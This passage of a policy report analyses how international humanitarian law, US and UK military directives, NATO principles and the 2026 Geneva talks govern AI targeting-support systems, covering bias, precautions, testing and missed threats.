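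The rule on precautions covers that check. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. Attackers have time to look at a supposed launcher from another angle if it has been parked all morning, but they may not if it seems about to fire.

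The Protocol also requires attackers to presume, when in doubt, that a school, a house or a place of worship is not serving a military purpose and that a person is a civilian. An "unknown" label from a classifier is therefore a reason to hold fire. But if the classifier has no "unknown" label, the commander may never learn that there was any doubt, and so may not apply the rule.

Proportionality prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A system that overlooks some civilians makes that harm look smaller. If staff know roughly what share of people it detects, they can correct for this:

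likely number of civilians = number detected / share the system detects

Suppose a system estimates the number of civilians near a target by counting phones, and it reports six in a town where 60 per cent of people carry a working phone. The better estimate is ten. The legal test is what a commander could reasonably have foreseen, so he is in a weak position if his staff knew the 60 per cent figure and used six anyway.

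Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an armed force can't create its own time pressure and then use it to excuse skipped checks. That argument is persuasive for planned strikes on fixed sites, such as the one in Minab, where the attacker chose the timetable. It applies much less to the Patriot crew of 2003, who believed a missile was a minute away.

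Article 36 of the Protocol adds a duty that applies before any attack. A state that develops or buys a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Lawyers debate whether software that only recommends targets counts as a means or method. When a state does review such software, its lawyers depend on the engineers' tests. Tests on only a few examples, such as five foreign ambulances, leave a lot of uncertainty, and the law sets no numerical limit on how much is acceptable.

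Human Rights Watch argues that if an attacker can't anticipate a system's effects, using it against people or objects breaks the rules even if no civilian is harmed. Taken literally, that would also rule out many older weapons, because no test predicts every effect. A more workable reading is that the attacker must know enough about the errors that matter where the system will operate.

### Is reducing bias a legal duty?

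Bruun and Bo, writing for SIPRI, argue that measures against bias may be a legal obligation as well as good practice. Their argument starts from the duty to take constant care to spare civilians, which requires armed forces to take active steps as well as avoid deliberate harm. The duty applies while staff plan operations, and arguably while developers choose training data and proxies. Bias is a foreseeable cause of wrongful attacks, and there are practical ways to reduce it. A state that could have used them and didn't may therefore have broken the law through negligence, even if no one intended harm.

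One fairly modest step would be for legal reviews to test for different error rates across groups of people. Another would be for buyers to insist on knowing what the training data contained and how people labelled it. Some government representatives told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without access to its training data, but it is unclear how many states share that attitude.

Lawyers disagree about several parts of the argument, including how specific a target profile (the description of what may be attacked) has to be. Some of SIPRI's experts thought that broad profiles are hard to reconcile with the duty to assess each person or object in context. Others replied that the law gives armed forces wide discretion. SIPRI suggests that this discretion ends where a criterion is unreasonable and produces foreseeable, systematic errors. On that view, an army could not rely on prepaid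 phones alone to identify fighters if it knew that most local users of those phones were migrant workers.

The other main dispute is whether the legal ban on "adverse distinction" (discrimination by race, sex, religion and similar traits) covers decisions about whom to attack. It clearly covers the treatment of prisoners and others in an army's power. If it also covers attacks, a system that regularly overlooks one minority when it counts civilians might be unlawful for that reason, as well as because it distorts the estimate of harm.

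People who accept the argument can still disagree about what it requires. Making data more representative means collecting more information about local people, which may invade their privacy. A company that builds a general-purpose model can't know every town where an army will use it. SIPRI wants states to say what they think the law requires, which suggests that its argument is at least as much about how the law could develop as about settled practice.

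The argument is strongest when the armed force already knows about the error. It also applies to errors unrelated to ethnicity or sex. If tests show that a detector mistakes folded crop sprayers for launchers, the duty to verify is the same as if it mistook hunters for fighters. But the argument doesn't cover missed threats, such as a bakery van that carries a bomb, because the duty is to spare civilians from attack and doesn't require the force to recognise attackers.

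### The rules that armed forces set for themselves

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The Pentagon revised it in January 2023, adding a decision flowchart for officials and a list of ethical principles, including minimising unintended bias. Breaking Defense reported that the revision imposed no major new limits on developing such weapons. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat who has publicly expressed concern about a hasty rewrite, summarises the directive's requirements in a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth. According to Gallego (2026), weapons must work as intended, operate within a limited area and allow people to stop them. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes him as saying they must also resist manipulation by an enemy.

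The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Software that points out targets to a missile battery's crew can be covered as part of the weapon, but a separate platform that draws up target lists isn't clearly covered. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for changing the definition so that software that combines sensor data and selects targets counts as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring more of what Maven does under the directive's testing rules.

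On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. By late November no new text appeared to be public. The update is meant to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to a passage of the memorandum quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office. Whoever writes the new version will decide whether testing against unfamiliar threats counts as an unnecessary barrier.

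NSPM-11 also applies to AI across the armed forces and intelligence agencies, including decision support. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it requires AI to be reliable, robust and controllable, and holds commanders personally accountable. The memorandum forbids "ideological bias", which is a different problem from a detector that misses lorries or misjudges hunters.

The current US military AI strategy dates from 9 January 2026. That day, Hegseth told the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. This removes limits that a company might put in its contract, such as Anthropic's limits on fully autonomous weapons. Only the law and the Pentagon's own policy then restrict how the models are used, so gaps in either matter more than before.

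Targeting doctrine deals with decision support more directly. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, reports that the Pentagon revised the doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change. The new version describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It warns against relying exclusively on AI and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical decisions, but that describes present practice, while the doctrine's chapter is about the future.

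Britain's equivalent is JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive from November 2024 on dependable AI. It covers AI throughout defence, not only in weapons, and builds on principles from 2022 that include reliability and reducing bias and harm. SIPRI notes that the 2022 policy named discriminatory results from skewed data as a particular concern. NATO's members agreed on six principles in 2021, including reliability within well-defined uses and steps to minimise unintended bias. The NATO principles are political commitments, so a member that ignores them faces no legal penalty.

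| Rule | Does it bind? | Does it cover decision support? | Relevant content |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Yes, inside the Pentagon, with waivers | Clearly only as part of a weapon | Bias, testing, enemy manipulation |
| US AI strategy and NSPM-11 (2026) | Yes, as orders to officials | Yes | Lawful use, reliability, "ideological bias" |
| US targeting doctrine (2026) | Commanders normally follow it | Yes | Over-reliance on AI, civilian harm |
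| UK JSP 936 (2024) | Yes, inside the Ministry of Defence | Yes | Bias, reliability |
| NATO principles (2021) | No | Yes | Bias, reliability in defined uses |

Reliability could include finding unfamiliar threats, but a programme can also call a system reliable because it works well on the threats in its test set. None of these documents appears to set a limit on how many real threats a system may miss. The binding ones place duties on officials but give no rights to outsiders, and whoever issued them can rewrite them. In the United States, Congress has added some oversight. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* describes a provision on giving notice when the directive is waived.

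### Fewer people to apply the rules

Rules on civilian harm need staff to carry them out, but the United States has cut those staff heavily, leaving one person on Central Command's civilian-harm team. US forces struck roughly 340 targets a day in Iran, so reviewing them all in an eight-hour shift would have given that person about 85 seconds for each.

Civilian-harm specialists were never meant to review every target, and lawyers and intelligence analysts also check for civilians. But the specialists are the most likely to ask about an odd detail, such as a football pitch beside a naval building, because looking for civilians is their whole job.

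The April doctrine added material on reducing civilian harm after the workforce had already shrunk. There is no public sign that the Pentagon has restored the posts. In June, Gallego asked whether the Pentagon's new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has anyone assigned to work on civilian harm as it develops, tests and fields weapons, according to DefenseScoop. He wanted an answer by 26 June, but none appears to be public.

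### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In March 2024, nine countries submitted a working paper on bias: Austria, Belgium, Canada, Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, Panama and Uruguay. They were concerned that systems built on data "reproduce existing inequalities". SIPRI cites the paper in support of staff training, legal reviews that look for bias, and enough openness about data to investigate harmful attacks. Ireland went further and proposed that any future rules include positive duties on bias. SIPRI found that, as of August 2025, the official outcome documents still did not cover bias.

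The United States has described bias differently. SIPRI cites a US statement from the 2024 talks, among other sources, for the view that bias can be deliberate and militarily justified. The two positions are compatible, but a rule against "bias" could be impossible to obey if it didn't distinguish unfair treatment from this kind of deliberate bias.

Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed by consensus on elements of a possible set of rules but left open whether the rules would be binding, as Anews reports. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention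 has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one party can block a proposal.

The conference gave the experts a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. It ended on 21 November after hours of argument over a few words. Diplomats said in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) that some formal sessions had earlier been cancelled because of Russian objections to procedure. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity.

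States that resist a treaty have arguments beyond self-interest. The United States and Russia have long maintained that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. US diplomats have added that better sensors and software can reduce civilian deaths, and that a broad ban might prevent that reduction. Another concern is falling behind. According to the revised US doctrine, faster warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems. Ukraine is in an especially difficult position because it is fighting a war in which both sides use increasingly autonomous drones, but LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports that it supported or was open to a protocol.

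Supporters of a treaty reply that general duties are too vague for this technology. A duty to take "feasible" precautions leaves each army to decide what was feasible, usually in secret. A specific rule, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, would be easier to check. It would also prevent weapons from targeting civilians mistaken for fighters, because a weapon that may attack only tanks and missile launchers would not have to classify people. Such a weapon could still mistake a crop sprayer for a launcher.

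Critics of the outcome have started to consider a separate process outside the convention, where no single state could block an agreement. In October, 163 states had backed a call in the UN General Assembly to negotiate an instrument, so a separate process would probably have enough support to start. However, the states whose armies have the most advanced systems would likely stay out.

Even a strong treaty from these talks would leave out much of the subject, because the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets themselves. Maven and Lavender, according to their users, leave the decision to a person. States and other groups held informal exchanges on military AI more broadly in Geneva in June 2026, under General Assembly resolution 80/58, but such exchanges don't make rules. For that meeting, Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis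 for targeting decisions until states can guarantee reliability, explanation and real human control.

A moratorium would prevent wrongful attacks that begin with a bad AI recommendation. It would also remove a tool that sometimes finds what people overlook. Without a controlled comparison of analysts with and without AI, it is hard to say whether a moratorium would make civilians safer.

### Who has to prevent a miss?

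Almost everything above concerns wrongful attacks. The original aim of Directive 3000.09, for example, as the Federation of American Scientists quotes it, was to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon Systems Directive* (Edwards, 2023) gives the same purpose for the revised version. A weapon that never fired would meet that aim. The directive also requires weapons to work as intended, which covers some failures to detect targets, but only targets that someone intended the weapon to find.

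This asymmetry makes sense because civilians on the other side have no say in how an attacking army sets its thresholds, so they need the law's protection. An army already has a strong incentive to protect its own soldiers. A legal duty never to miss a threat could also do harm, because the easiest way to comply would be to lower the threshold, which would risk more wrongful attacks.

The law covers misses to some extent. Under the Protocol, each side must protect the civilians under its control from the dangers of military operations, as far as feasible. Human rights law can go further. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated the right to life before the Beslan school siege of 2004, because the authorities had fairly specific warning of an attack and did too little to prevent it. That duty would be much harder to apply to a lorry that no system had flagged,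 because it concerned a warning officials already had.

Militaries seem to respond reasonably well, out of self-interest, to threats that are already causing losses. In September 2026 Hegseth ordered faster approval of defences against drones, though no treaty required it. Legal reviews of anti-drone weapons should take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the information they need, and sensors that aren't weapons avoid extensive review. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

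It works less well for threats that haven't happened yet. Suppose a certain kind of surprise attack has a one in 20 chance of occurring in any year, and the officer in charge of the warning system holds the post for three years. The chance that no such attack occurs in that time is:

(19/20)^3 ≈ 86 per cent

An officer who neglects the threat will therefore probably never see the consequences, while one who pays for tests and extra guards has to justify the expense every year. False alarms annoy people daily, but people usually don't notice a miss until it causes a disaster. Those who die may be civilians near the border, who had no more say over the threshold than civilians on the other side.

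Self-interest is therefore a poor substitute for a rule when a rare threat could kill many people. A defence ministry could make such a rule without relying on humanitarian law. It could require separate test results for each type of threat and have someone outside the programme check them. In the United States, DOT&E would be well suited to do the checking if it had the staff.
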